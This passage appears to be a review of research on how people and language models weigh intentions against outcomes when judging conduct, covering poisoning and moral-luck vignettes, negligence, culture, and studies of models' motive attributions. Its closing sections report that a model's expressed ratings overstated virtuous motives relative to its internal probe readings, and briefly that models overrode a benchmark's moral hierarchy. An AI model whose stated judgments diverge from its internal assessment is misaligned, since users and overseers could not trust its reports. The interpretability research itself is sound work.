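# How language models weigh intentions against consequences when judging human conduct

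## Intention, outcome and the kinds of moral verdict

Someone judging another person's conduct can consider what the person intended and what resulted. The two usually support the same verdict, but they conflict when a person causes harm by accident or tries to cause harm and fails. Whoever is judging must then decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists have asked people to judge such cases since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have given them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these chatbots whether a friend, a colleague or they themselves behaved badly.

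### The coffee case

One much-used case comes from a brain-imaging study, *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave people short stories, each with four versions. In one story, Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace gets coffee for them both and puts white powder in her friend's cup. The versions differ in what Grace believes the powder is and in what it really is, and so in whether her friend lives.

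| What Grace believes | What the powder is | What happens | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | Her friend is fine | Neutral act |
| Sugar | Poison | Her friend dies | Accidental harm |
| Poison | Sugar | Her friend is fine | Attempted harm |
| Poison | Poison | Her friend dies | Intentional harm |

The names vary slightly between studies. In *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Kronbichler, Stelzig-Schöler and colleagues (2021) gave a German version of the stories to patients and healthy controls. They call the last case "intended harm".

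Grace does the same thing with the spoon in all four cases. A judge who is harsher on attempted harm than on the neutral act must be responding to Grace's belief, because her friend is fine in both cases. A judge who is harsher on accidental harm than on the neutral act seems to be responding to the friend's death, because Grace's belief is innocent in both. Tsoi and Young report in *Moral reasoning* (2018) that adults usually condemn attempted harm more than accidental harm.

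The accident and the neutral act differ in more than their outcomes. *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment* (Young and Saxe, 2008) explains that in stories built this way, each belief is true for one outcome and false for the other. When sugar becomes poison, the friend dies and Grace's belief also becomes false. *How We Read People's Moral Minds* (Young, 2011) describes another version that separates these changes. Grace mistakes poison for sugar and stirs it into a co-worker's coffee, but the co-worker forgets to drink it. Participants judged this Grace more like the one who killed her co-worker than like the one who served real sugar. They also tended to think that her false belief was somewhat unjustified. Part of the apparent response to the death is therefore a response to her false belief.

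Another solution is to make the outcome depend on chance after the person has acted. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) wrote a story in which Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The metal burns the partner's hand in one version, while in the other the partner happens to let go and isn't burned.

### Intention, motive, belief and foresight

Researchers use the word "intention" loosely. In *Which Matters More*, for instance, a woman named Sun Yao sprays insecticide. In the version with a "negative" intention, she believes that her neighbour is at home and knows that the spray will do harm. Readers learn what she thinks but have to guess whether she wants the neighbour hurt. In the coffee case, too, they learn what the character believes about the powder but have to infer a wish to kill.

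Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, breaks the everyday idea of intentional action into parts. Beliefs and desires go into a plan, the plan leads to an act, and the act has results. In the failed poisoning, Grace's belief is that the powder is poison, and her intention is to kill her friend. Her motive is her reason for wanting her friend dead, which might be an inheritance or an old grudge. The story gives no motive, so a judge who wants one has to make it up.

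Motives can change a verdict even when nobody meant any harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which a driver causes an accident while speeding to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. The accident is the same in both versions, but people thought worse of the driver's state of mind when he was hiding cocaine, and saw more recklessness or selfishness in it.

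Foresight is the expectation that a result will follow, whether or not one wants it. Suppose Grace thinks the powder is toxic and stirs it in only because she is curious to see whether it dissolves. She foresees the death without aiming at it. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a result intentional. A standard definition, set out in Cushman's 2008 paper, requires the agent to both desire and foresee the outcome. Another also requires the outcome to come about by the means the agent planned.

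Because of that dispute, Cushman varied belief and desire separately, and two examples in the paper show that they affect whether an act is wrong differently. A host who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisoned does wrong even if she doesn't want to hurt him, but she does nothing wrong by serving it if she only hopes it is poisoned and doesn't believe it at all.

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and it requires no harmful belief or intention. If Grace spoons powder out of an unmarked jar in a chemical plant without asking what it is, she neither intends nor expects harm, but many people would still blame her. Cushman's 2015 review places negligence between accident and intention and treats it as a failure of planning. Grace went ahead with a plan that a little more thought would have ruled out. Courts often judge negligence by an external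 standard rather than by what the person actually foresaw. Kupfer and colleagues cite an English case, *Nettleship v Weston*, under which a learner driver may have to meet the standard of a qualified one.

The table has no separate row for negligence, which falls under accidental harm, meaning any harm by someone who neither meant nor foresaw it. If one reader of the coffee story assumes that anybody would have trusted the jar and another assumes that Grace should have read the label, they may disagree about how much she is to blame even if they give the death the same weight. Knowing the outcome adds to the problem, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. *Means to an end* (Davenport and Coley, 2025) lists this hindsight bias among the explanations for harsh judgments of accidents.

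### Established intentions and stated intentions

In all these stories, the narrator tells the reader what the agent thought. The welding story includes the line "Jenny does not want to burn her partner's hand", and the reader has no reason to doubt it.

In real cases, no narrator tells us what the agent intended. Suppose the police find Grace beside her dead friend, and she tells them she thought the powder was sugar. This is a stated intention, meaning what the agent says she meant. It may be true, it may be a lie, or she may have since persuaded herself of it. Before anyone can decide how much an innocent intention should count, they have to decide whether she had one. They might look at the label on the jar or at how she behaved when her friend collapsed. Kupfer and colleagues note that in criminal trials the judge or jury typically has to infer the accused's state of mind. Lawmakers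 give the difficulty of proving it as one reason for strict liability offences, where a court can convict with little or no proof of a guilty mind.

The distinction matters for any claim that language models favour intentions. A model might be lenient with Grace because it gives great weight to an innocent intention once the facts are certain, or because it readily believes what people say about themselves. A model could have either trait without the other. The first may lead it to undervalue the harm to the friend, while the second lets anyone with a good excuse fool it. The original coffee story can reveal only the first trait, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt Grace.

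### Wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment

Researchers also ask different questions about the same act. Questions about wrongness concern the act itself. In 2008, Cushman asked "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?", with answers from 1 to 7. Questions about permissibility concern whether morality allows the act, which Kronbichler and colleagues measured on a scale from completely forbidden to completely permissible. Questions about blame concern how much blame the person deserves, and questions about punishment concern whether others should penalize the person and how severely.

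Cushman's paper begins with a case that suggests these four questions are distinct. Hal and Peter drink beer at a bar, drive away drunk and lose control of their cars on an icy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, by Cushman's account, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it does not feel right to let Peter go with a fine or to lock Hal up for hitting a tree. Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck, because the men differ only in something neither controlled.

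A person might also call an act forbidden and still think it deserves no punishment. Davenport and Coley give the example of someone who believes in prison reform. Judgments of character are different again. As Cushman observed in 2015, a man who has wished for years that his elderly neighbour would die of a heart attack has done nothing wrong, but most people would think less of him for it.

Outcomes generally affect judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness, so a comparison between models and people is fair only if both get the same stories and the same question. If the human participants rated how much blame Grace deserves and the model rated how wrong her act was, the model would appear to give intentions more weight than people do, even if it would answer each question exactly as they do.

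### Judging an act and choosing one

Many tests of language models' moral judgment use trolley problems, which concern whether it is right to harm one person to save several, rather than how to weigh intentions against consequences. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. A consequentialist, who holds that the right act is the one with the best results, pulls the lever. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, may refuse. Refusal is especially likely in the transplant version, where a surgeon can save five patients only by killing a healthy person for the organs. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes both kinds of dilemma. The models tended to override the benchmark's specified moral hierarchy in the transplant case and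 followed it more readily in the lever case.

The person at the lever knows the results in advance, wants to save lives and only has to decide what to do. Grace has already acted, and the question is what to think of her. Kronbichler and colleagues also separate a moral decision from a judgment about an act and from an inference about the person who did it. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they call heavy reliance on outcomes in the coffee case a "utilitarian approach", which is misleading. A utilitarian who would pull the lever without hesitation may also want the failed poisoner imprisoned because she is likely to try again.

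Studies add to the confusion by using "intention" and "accidental" in different senses. In trolley research, "intention" often marks the difference between harm used as a means and harm foreseen as a side effect, one of the three principles investigated in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006). *Moral judgment reloaded*, which provides a revised set of dilemmas for researchers, calls an innocent victim's death "accidental" when it is an unwanted side effect of saving others. A rescuer who knows that the victim will die has no equivalent in the coffee case, where Grace has no idea that anyone is in danger when she poisons her friend by accident.

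### How a language model is made

A model acquires its way of judging in stages. Developers first train a neural network on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone gives it the coffee story, it may write more of the story. Its training text includes court reports, novels, philosophy and internet forum arguments, and very probably the published coffee case itself. Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with suitable answers. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same request, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that has gone through these later stages is called a fine-tuned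 model, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using one.

Any of the stages could affect how a model judges Grace. *CORDA* suggests that, in the last stage, safety training teaches models to avoid answers that resemble harm, which may leave them avoiding such answers by habit instead of applying moral principles flexibly. If so, a fine-tuned model might judge any story with poison in it harshly, whether Grace wrongly believes the cup is poisoned or doesn't know that it is. It would then condemn both attempted and accidental harm more strongly, and a researcher who looked at only one of the two would misread the cause.

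A model favours intentions relative to people if intentions account for a larger share of the variation in its verdicts than in those of human participants given the same cases and the same question. It could also weigh the two as people do, or favour outcomes. If there is a difference, the next question is where it comes from, and whether a base model already has it before being trained to give answers that people like. How much weight models should give intentions is a separate question. The human average would not settle it, since people disagree with one another about accidents, and they may be wrong to want so much more punishment for Peter than for Hal.

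## How people weigh intention and outcome

People condemn attempted harm more than accidental harm, but the size of the difference depends partly on what the experimenter asks. Two quantities make the experiments easier to compare. The intention effect is the change in a verdict when only the agent's intention or belief changes, and the outcome effect is the change when only the result does. The intention share is the intention effect divided by the sum of the two effects. It would be 100% for a judge who cared only about what Grace believed and 0% for one who cared only about whether her friend survived.

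### Belief, desire and consequence

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Cushman. He wrote eight versions of the welding story, separately varying what Jenny wants, what she expects and whether the metal burns her partner's hand, and he did the same for seven other stories. Volunteers on a website read one version of each story. One group of 160 rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved.

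The agent's belief accounted for 62% of the variability in wrongness ratings, desire for 21% and the consequence for only 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. These percentages exaggerate the influence of the larger factor because they grow with the square of the difference in ratings. Their square roots give relative distances on the seven-point scale. On that rough calculation, the intention share is about 88% for wrongness and 69% for blame, where "intention" means changing both what Jenny wants and what she expects.

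Judgments of wrongness and blame differed most for attempted harm. When Jenny meant to burn her partner but the partner let go, the lucky escape reduced her blame more than the wrongness of her act. When she burned her partner by accident, the injury added more to her blame than to the wrongness. In further tests, judgments of permissibility resembled those of wrongness, and judgments of punishment resembled those of blame.

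These results partly explain an old disagreement. Psychologists in the tradition of Jean Piaget, who studied children's moral judgment in the 1930s, held that adults judge mainly by intention. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain behaviour, held that people first look for whoever caused the harm and then consider intention. Cushman points out that Piaget's followers usually asked whether someone had behaved badly, while attribution theorists asked about blame, responsibility and punishment. The results also differed from what attribution theorists expected, which was that people would blame an agent only if she both caused the harm and meant it. The effects of belief, desire and consequence were largely additive, and people blamed Jenny a little even for a burn she had neither wanted nor expected.

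Cushman proposed that people judge conduct through two mental processes. In one, they start with an action and consider the mental states behind it. In the other, they start with a harm and look for the person who caused it. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on the first process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both.

Cushman's most surprising finding is that people assign less blame and punishment for a failed attempt at harm when the harm comes about independently than when no harm occurs at all. For example, if Grace tries and fails to poison her friend, people would blame her less if the friend died that afternoon of a bee sting than if the friend were fine, even though Grace did and intended exactly the same thing. This makes more sense if two processes compete than if people simply add bad intentions to bad results. The death makes people look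 for its cause, and when they trace it to the bee, they blame Grace less.

### One ending or two

Moral luck is a puzzle only if people blame Peter more than Hal and also believe that nobody should be held responsible for what they cannot control. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery doubted that most people hold both views. Most earlier experiments had shown each participant only one ending, so participants could not compare two agents.

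In the researchers' main story, a mother is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version the mother is called Anna and returns to find her son drowned, while in the other she is called Beth and finds him standing where she left him. The researchers kept answers from 196 participants who read about one mother and 95 who read about both. The table gives the outcome effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average ratings divided by a measure of their spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

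| Question | Outcome effect, one ending read | Outcome effect, both endings read | Readers of both who rated Anna and Beth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people saw both mothers, most of the outcome effect disappeared for every question except those about blame and punishment. A small minority of people produced the remaining effect on blame, and more than half of the effect on punishment remained. The researchers then asked another group directly, and 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment. A second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, gave similar results. Of those who read both endings, 83% assigned the same blame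 whether or not children died, and 55% assigned the same punishment.

A person who has just given Anna a six may give Beth a six simply to be consistent. Kneer and Machery regard such comparison as reflection, which is what they wanted to measure. They also asked 121 people the general question without any story, and about three quarters agreed that two people who differ only in luck should get the same verdict on wrongness, blame and permissibility. A desire to look consistent with an earlier answer can't explain that result. Still, as they acknowledge, people normally see only one ending in ordinary life and in court. The single-ending ratings are therefore a better guide to how people judge, while the paired ratings better reflect how people think they should judge.

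Among people who read one ending, the outcome affected wrongness about as much as it affected blame, which conflicts with the large gap Cushman had found between the two. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much blame the agent "deserves", while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the mother was for leaving her son alone. The first question can be read as being about the death, and the second as being about the decision. For example, a reckless driver who gets home safely is blameworthy for driving that way, even though there is no crash to blame him for.

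### Hindsight and negligence

To find out why the ending matters to people who see only one, Kneer and Machery put more questions to 566 people who had read about either Anna or Beth. Those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for the others. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, but were no more inclined to say that she had believed it. The drowning therefore raised their idea of how careful she should have been.

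Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), followed this up with ten experiments involving 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

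Among people who read only one ending, the deaths raised ratings of blame by 0.70 and of punishment by 1.18, again in Cohen's d. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The effect on blame passed mainly through two judgments. People who read about the flood thought that Ms. Russel had had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, and they therefore thought her more negligent and blamed her more. Once the analysis accounted for these judgments, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

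Mediation analysis can't show which judgment came first. A reader might decide that Ms. Russel is to blame and then call the flood likely to justify blaming her. The experiments in which Kneer and Skoczeń intervened on the probability are better evidence. In one, participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The two groups then no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought Ms. Russel was. The outcome effect fell to 0.38 for blame and 0.63 for punishment, roughly half its earlier size.

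Hindsight seems to account for much of the effect on blame, but perhaps not all of it. Some of the rest may be a direct response to the deaths, and some may be hindsight that the expert failed to remove, since more than half of the participants still put the objective chance of a flood above 5%.

Describing both possible endings and then saying which one happened also reduced the outcome's effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending reduced these effects much less. When participants compared two farmers side by side, effects of 0.49 on blame and 0.63 on punishment remained. These were larger than in the bath story, although most people still blamed the two farmers equally. A second set of experiments, about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a car, produced largely the same pattern.

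In all these stories the researchers varied the ending and then asked how negligent the agent seemed. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin also varied the negligence in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023). They argue that when a story doesn't mention precautions, readers assume the agent took none, and that readers assume worse carelessness when the accident is worse. If Jenny burns her partner, for instance, readers may think she should have asked the teacher or suggested gloves. An experimenter who doesn't measure negligence would then mistake a response to carelessness for a response to the burn.

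Two new experiments used a story from a 1989 experiment by Mark Alicke and a colleague. In the story, Peter Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom, who turns out to be either a burglar or an innocent friend of the family. In the first new experiment, which had 300 participants, Garmess used either a gun or a baseball bat. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave him two points more punishment when he killed the friend than when he killed the burglar. How negligent they thought he was accounted for about 1.7 of those points, and the direct effect of the victim's identity was too small to distinguish from zero.

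That result may have come from a weak contrast between the outcomes, since many people consider a burglar's death bad too. In the second experiment, with 241 participants, the burglar ran away unharmed, and in some versions Garmess carried no weapon and only called out. This time the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment, and more than half of the effect was not explained by judgments of negligence, causal responsibility or intention. People punished Garmess severely only if they thought him negligent and the friend had died. When he was unarmed, the outcome did not significantly affect any verdict, even though the friend still fell down the stairs and died.

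Nobes and colleagues recount an earlier study by two members of their team, in which a driver steers through a pile of leaves that hides either some sticks or two children. In that study, 3% of participants wanted to jail the driver who hit the sticks, and 80% wanted to jail the one who hit the children. The outcome's direct effect on judgments of blame and wrongness was much smaller in both studies.

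Nobes and colleagues also tested whether it matters who tells the story, which most researchers ignore. The original story reported Garmess's own account of the killing, so they gave half of the participants in the first experiment that version and the other half a version that presented the events as fact. The two groups' verdicts were about equally severe overall. However, people who read the factual version thought it much more wrong to use the gun than the bat (6.3 against 4.3), while those who read his testimony saw little difference (5.6 against 5.0). The researchers suspect that some readers didn't believe him when he said there had been no time to think. This is thin evidence that people treat an agent's account differently from a narrator's, because the pattern was only marginally significant across the three verdicts together.

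### The path model of blame

If negligence matters so much, a theory of blame has to explain how people arrive at it. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed one in 2014, which they call the path model. It treats blame as the result of a series of questions. Nobes and colleagues set out the part that deals with accidents:

1. Did the agent cause the harm?
2. Should she have prevented it? Malle and colleagues call this obligation.
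3. Could she have prevented it? This is capacity, and it has a mental side, being able to foresee the harm, and a physical side, being able to stop it.

An agent who caused harm by accident is to blame if they had a duty to prevent it and could have foreseen and prevented it. If Grace poisoned her friend with powder from a jar that somebody else had filled with poison and labelled "sugar", she is not to blame, because she had no way of foreseeing the harm. If the jar was unmarked, she is to blame, because she could have foreseen the danger and asked what was in it. Malle and colleagues say that this mental capacity to foresee and prevent harm is the basis of the legal concept of negligence.

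In this model, a bad outcome gives people a reason to ask the questions and some evidence for answering them, because careless acts cause harm more often than careful ones. The outcome itself adds no blame. Malle and colleagues point out that outcomes often have only a modest effect on blame. In a 2000 review of many studies, the average correlation between outcome severity and blame was only 0.17.

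Alicke's culpable control model reverses the order. It proposes that harm makes people want to blame someone, and that they then persuade themselves the person was careless. The experiments with Garmess are evidence against a strong version of this. A judge who only wanted a culprit should have blamed him for the friend's death even when he was unarmed, but participants blamed him hardly more than when the burglar escaped. Nobes and colleagues accept that the influence may run in both directions. They also note that the path model, which is about blame, would not have predicted the strong direct effect on punishment that they found. That finding fits Cushman's second process better, although his current account leaves out negligence.

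### Praise, age and mental effort

Kupfer and colleagues conclude in their review of the field that praise usually depends less on intent than blame does. People blame someone much less for a harm outside that person's control, but a lack of control over a good result reduces praise less. Learning that an act was intentional also increases blame for a bad act more than it increases praise for a good one. Motives still affect praise, since people admire the same help more when it comes from altruism than from self-interest. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with blame because it harms the target and may provoke retaliation, while praise does little harm and is safe to give. An intention share measured on harmful acts may therefore overstate how much intention matters in judgments of helpful ones.

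Age also affects these judgments. At about three, children often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, they are less likely to call an accident naughty, but they still choose punishments based on the outcome until about seven. Between roughly 60 and 90, people again become harsher on accidents. Kupfer and colleagues doubt that the young or the old ignore a person's state of mind altogether. Older adults see more negligence in accidents than younger adults do, and children are more lenient when the person took care.

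Judging by intentions also seems to take effort. People doing a second mental task can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they condemn accidents more than they otherwise would. Their judgments of attempted harm don't change. Kupfer and colleagues think that forgiving an accident means overriding a reaction to the harm, which is difficult while doing something else. A failed attempt provokes no such reaction. In line with this, people who reason better and more deliberately are more forgiving of accidents.

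The relationship between judge and agent also matters. In one American experiment, when strong partisans learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason, they reduced their blame less for a member of the other party than for a member of their own. People are generally more lenient with relatives and friends than with strangers, but few researchers have tested whether they also interpret the intentions of people close to them more charitably.

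### Differences between societies

Kneer and Machery recruited Americans online, as did Kneer and Skoczeń, and most participants in the experiments with Garmess were British or American. In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues studied a much wider range of people, from ten communities. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. Another team found in 2019 that Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than attempted ones, the reverse of the usual Western pattern.

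Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, a doctrine anthropologists call the opacity of mind. People settling a dispute there may discuss what someone did and its consequences, and leave intentions aside. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that working out other people's motives is most useful to those who can choose whom to deal with, and less useful where kinship fixes a person's partners. If two groups might fight over a death, they can agree more easily on who caused it than on whether that person meant to.

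Nobes and colleagues read the same results differently. Both studies used a story about physical harm in which a man trips at a crowded party and his hand hits a seated stranger in the face, badly bruising the stranger's eye. A Yasawan who condemns the man may think he should have looked where he was going. If so, Yasawans could give a person's state of mind as much weight as Californians do but judge carelessness more strictly. Neither study measured perceived negligence, so the data don't show which reading is right.

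Barrett and a colleague cautioned in 2021 against sorting cultures into those that consider mental states and those that don't, because the weight people gave to intentions varied within every society. Kupfer and colleagues note that when the Turkana of East Africa suspect a man of deserting a cattle raid, the community discusses his motives, such as cowardice, before punishing him. In recent experiments that gave participants equally clear information about intent for disgusting and harmful acts, intent mattered as much for both, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. Researchers once thought that people everywhere largely ignore intent when they judge violations of purity, such as breaking food and sex taboos.

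People weigh intention and outcome differently depending on the question, the design and the population, so there is no single human weighting against which to measure a language model. A comparison that matches the question and population can still mislead if the designs differ. A chatbot that judges Anna in one conversation and Beth in another is like a person who reads only one ending, while a chatbot that judges both in the same conversation can compare them. Comparing its paired answers with human ratings of single endings would make it look less sensitive to outcomes than people are, even if it answered exactly as people do when they see both endings. The experiments on Anna, Ms. Russel and Garmess also hold the agent's intention fixed, so they can measure an outcome effect but not an intention share. Measuring that share requires a design like Cushman's, which varies both intention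 and outcome.

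## The motives models attribute when none is stated

A judge has to decide what someone intended before weighing it, and in the coffee and welding stories the narrator mostly tells readers what the person intended. Suppose instead that readers learn only that Grace put white powder from a jar into her friend's coffee, and that the friend died. Two judges both give the intention 70% of the weight and the harm 30%, and both rate the death 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. One suspects some ill will and rates it 4, so her blame for Grace is 5.8. The other rates the ill will 1 and blames Grace less, at 3.7, even though both judges use the same weights.

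A researcher who assumed that both judges saw an accident could easily misread that difference and conclude that the kinder one cared less about the friend's death and so favoured intentions. To avoid this mistake, she would have to state the motive in the story or ask each judge what motive they saw.

*How inferred motives shape moral judgements*, a 2022 review by Carlson, Bigman and colleagues, reports that people can think less of a helpful act merely because its motive might be selfish, and can excuse a harmful act because its motive was principled.

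### A physician reports a colleague

The most direct evidence on how models attribute motives comes from a story about whistleblowing. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer keeps quiet, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells the authorities or tells a national newspaper. Readers never learn why, and might attribute the choice to a sense of duty, a wish to protect others, ambition, or a desire to ruin a colleague.

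Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the story to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They compared the answers with published ratings from two groups of people. One group of 125 read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, and another of 742 read that they had heard about it some time afterwards. All of them rated 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted and 16 about his character, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives:

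- duty, such as wanting "to do the right thing"
- concern for others, such as wanting to help them
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- hostility, such as wanting to humiliate others.

Each model answered each version of the story 200 times for each human group, taking the role of a German of a particular age, gender and student status.

Models and people both generally rated Dr Bauer's character higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and highest when he went to the compliance department or the authorities. Across the four versions, each model's average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller human group at about 0.9 or higher. With only four averages, however, a high correlation is limited evidence of close agreement. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost the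 same.

The models and the smaller group of people attributed different motives to Dr Bauer. When he reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, the group's ratings of his concern for others did not change, and their ratings of his hostility rose by 0.66 points. All five models rated his concern for others higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while their hostility ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49. Averaged across all conditions, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, but self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower. The gap in hostility was widest when he went to the newspaper. The smaller group rated his hostility at 3.68, just above the middle of the scale, and the models rated it between 1.32 and 2.63.

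Some of this may come from how models use a rating scale. Gemini, for example, gave every duty statement the maximum rating whenever Dr Bauer went to the compliance department or the authorities. But Wu and Dreher point out that adjusting the scale would not remove the disagreement about which motives a report reveals.

All five models also rated the reporting physician's character above the smaller group's average, by 0.12 to 1.17 points depending on the model and on whom he told. Among people, each extra point of hostility attributed to him went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives. This link was significantly weaker or absent in four of the five models. Those four apparently attributed less hostility to him and may also have given it less weight, which is surprising if models favour intentions, as they are thought to.

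That finding is less certain than the difference in motives. The models' ratings clustered towards the ends of the scale, which can distort the estimated links. Each model also rated motives and character in a single answer, so it might have judged the man good first and then chosen good motives to fit. Even at the human rate, a gap of 1.07 points in hostility would raise a character rating by only about 0.15, so most of the difference in character ratings must come from something else, perhaps the models' higher ratings for duty and concern.

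### Internal readings and ratings

A model may give a low hostility rating because it registers little hostility in the story, or it may register more than it reports, perhaps because its later training discouraged it from accusing whistleblowers of malice. A high duty rating could likewise match what the model registers or exceed it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to separate these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

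As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers use labelled examples to choose weights that make the total high for examples with one label and low for the rest.

Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on texts about 70 everyday events, with four endings per event. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the ending, he does so because he believes in respecting rules, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to move into the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. The four texts differ only in their last sentence, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the event. Three volunteers judged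 the motives in these texts and agreed with the labels 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer with one of the 12 statements at a time. They took two measurements at the point where the model was about to answer. The probe's total gave what they call the internal reading. The probabilities that the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6 gave an average rating, from which they calculated the expressed reading. To put both on one scale, they used the everyday texts as fixed points:

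reading = (score for Dr Bauer − average score for texts with the opposite motive) ÷ (average score for texts with the motive − average score for texts with the opposite motive)

A reading of 1 therefore matches texts that state the motive, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treat duty and hostility as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. Readings can fall outside this range. If the hostile texts averaged 2 on the duty statements and the dutiful texts averaged 4.5, a rating of 5 for Dr Bauer would become a reading of 1.2.

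The expressed reading would be lower than the internal one if the model's answers understated the motive, and higher if they overstated it. Wu and Shi set these predictions and their analysis in advance, then ran the test with 200 new simulated respondents per version. The table shows the two versions they had chosen for the decisive comparison.

| Motive | Told compliance department: internal | Told compliance department: expressed | Told authorities: internal | Told authorities: expressed |
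|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and hostility, the ratings and the internal readings were both near zero and did not differ significantly. The low ratings therefore reflect a weak internal signal, with no sign that the model attributed these motives more strongly internally than in its ratings. For duty and concern, the ratings exceeded the internal readings by roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Gemma rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of the characters in the everyday texts who explicitly acted from duty.

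To check that the probe could detect hostility in this story despite the near-zero reading, Wu and Shi added a sentence stating that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, and the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt raised the internal reading less, by 0.24, and the expressed reading by 0.20.

The self-interest probe did worse on the same kind of check. A sentence that made the two physicians rivals for a position raised the expressed reading by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The probe apparently missed something that influenced the rating, so its low reading in the original story is weaker evidence that Gemma detected no self-interest there. The hostility result is also consistent with slight suppression. The expressed readings were 0.12 and 0.15 below the internal ones, and both estimates lie at the edge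 of their 95% intervals. Suppression of that size would still be smaller than the effect of the one sentence about resentment.

### Motives in free text

Asking a judge to rate a character's hostility suggests that motive to the judge. Wu and Shi used a similar story to find out which motives come up unprompted. In it, Stephan, who works for an insurance company, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier survey, 201 people had explained in their own words why they thought he kept quiet or reported it. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four versions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

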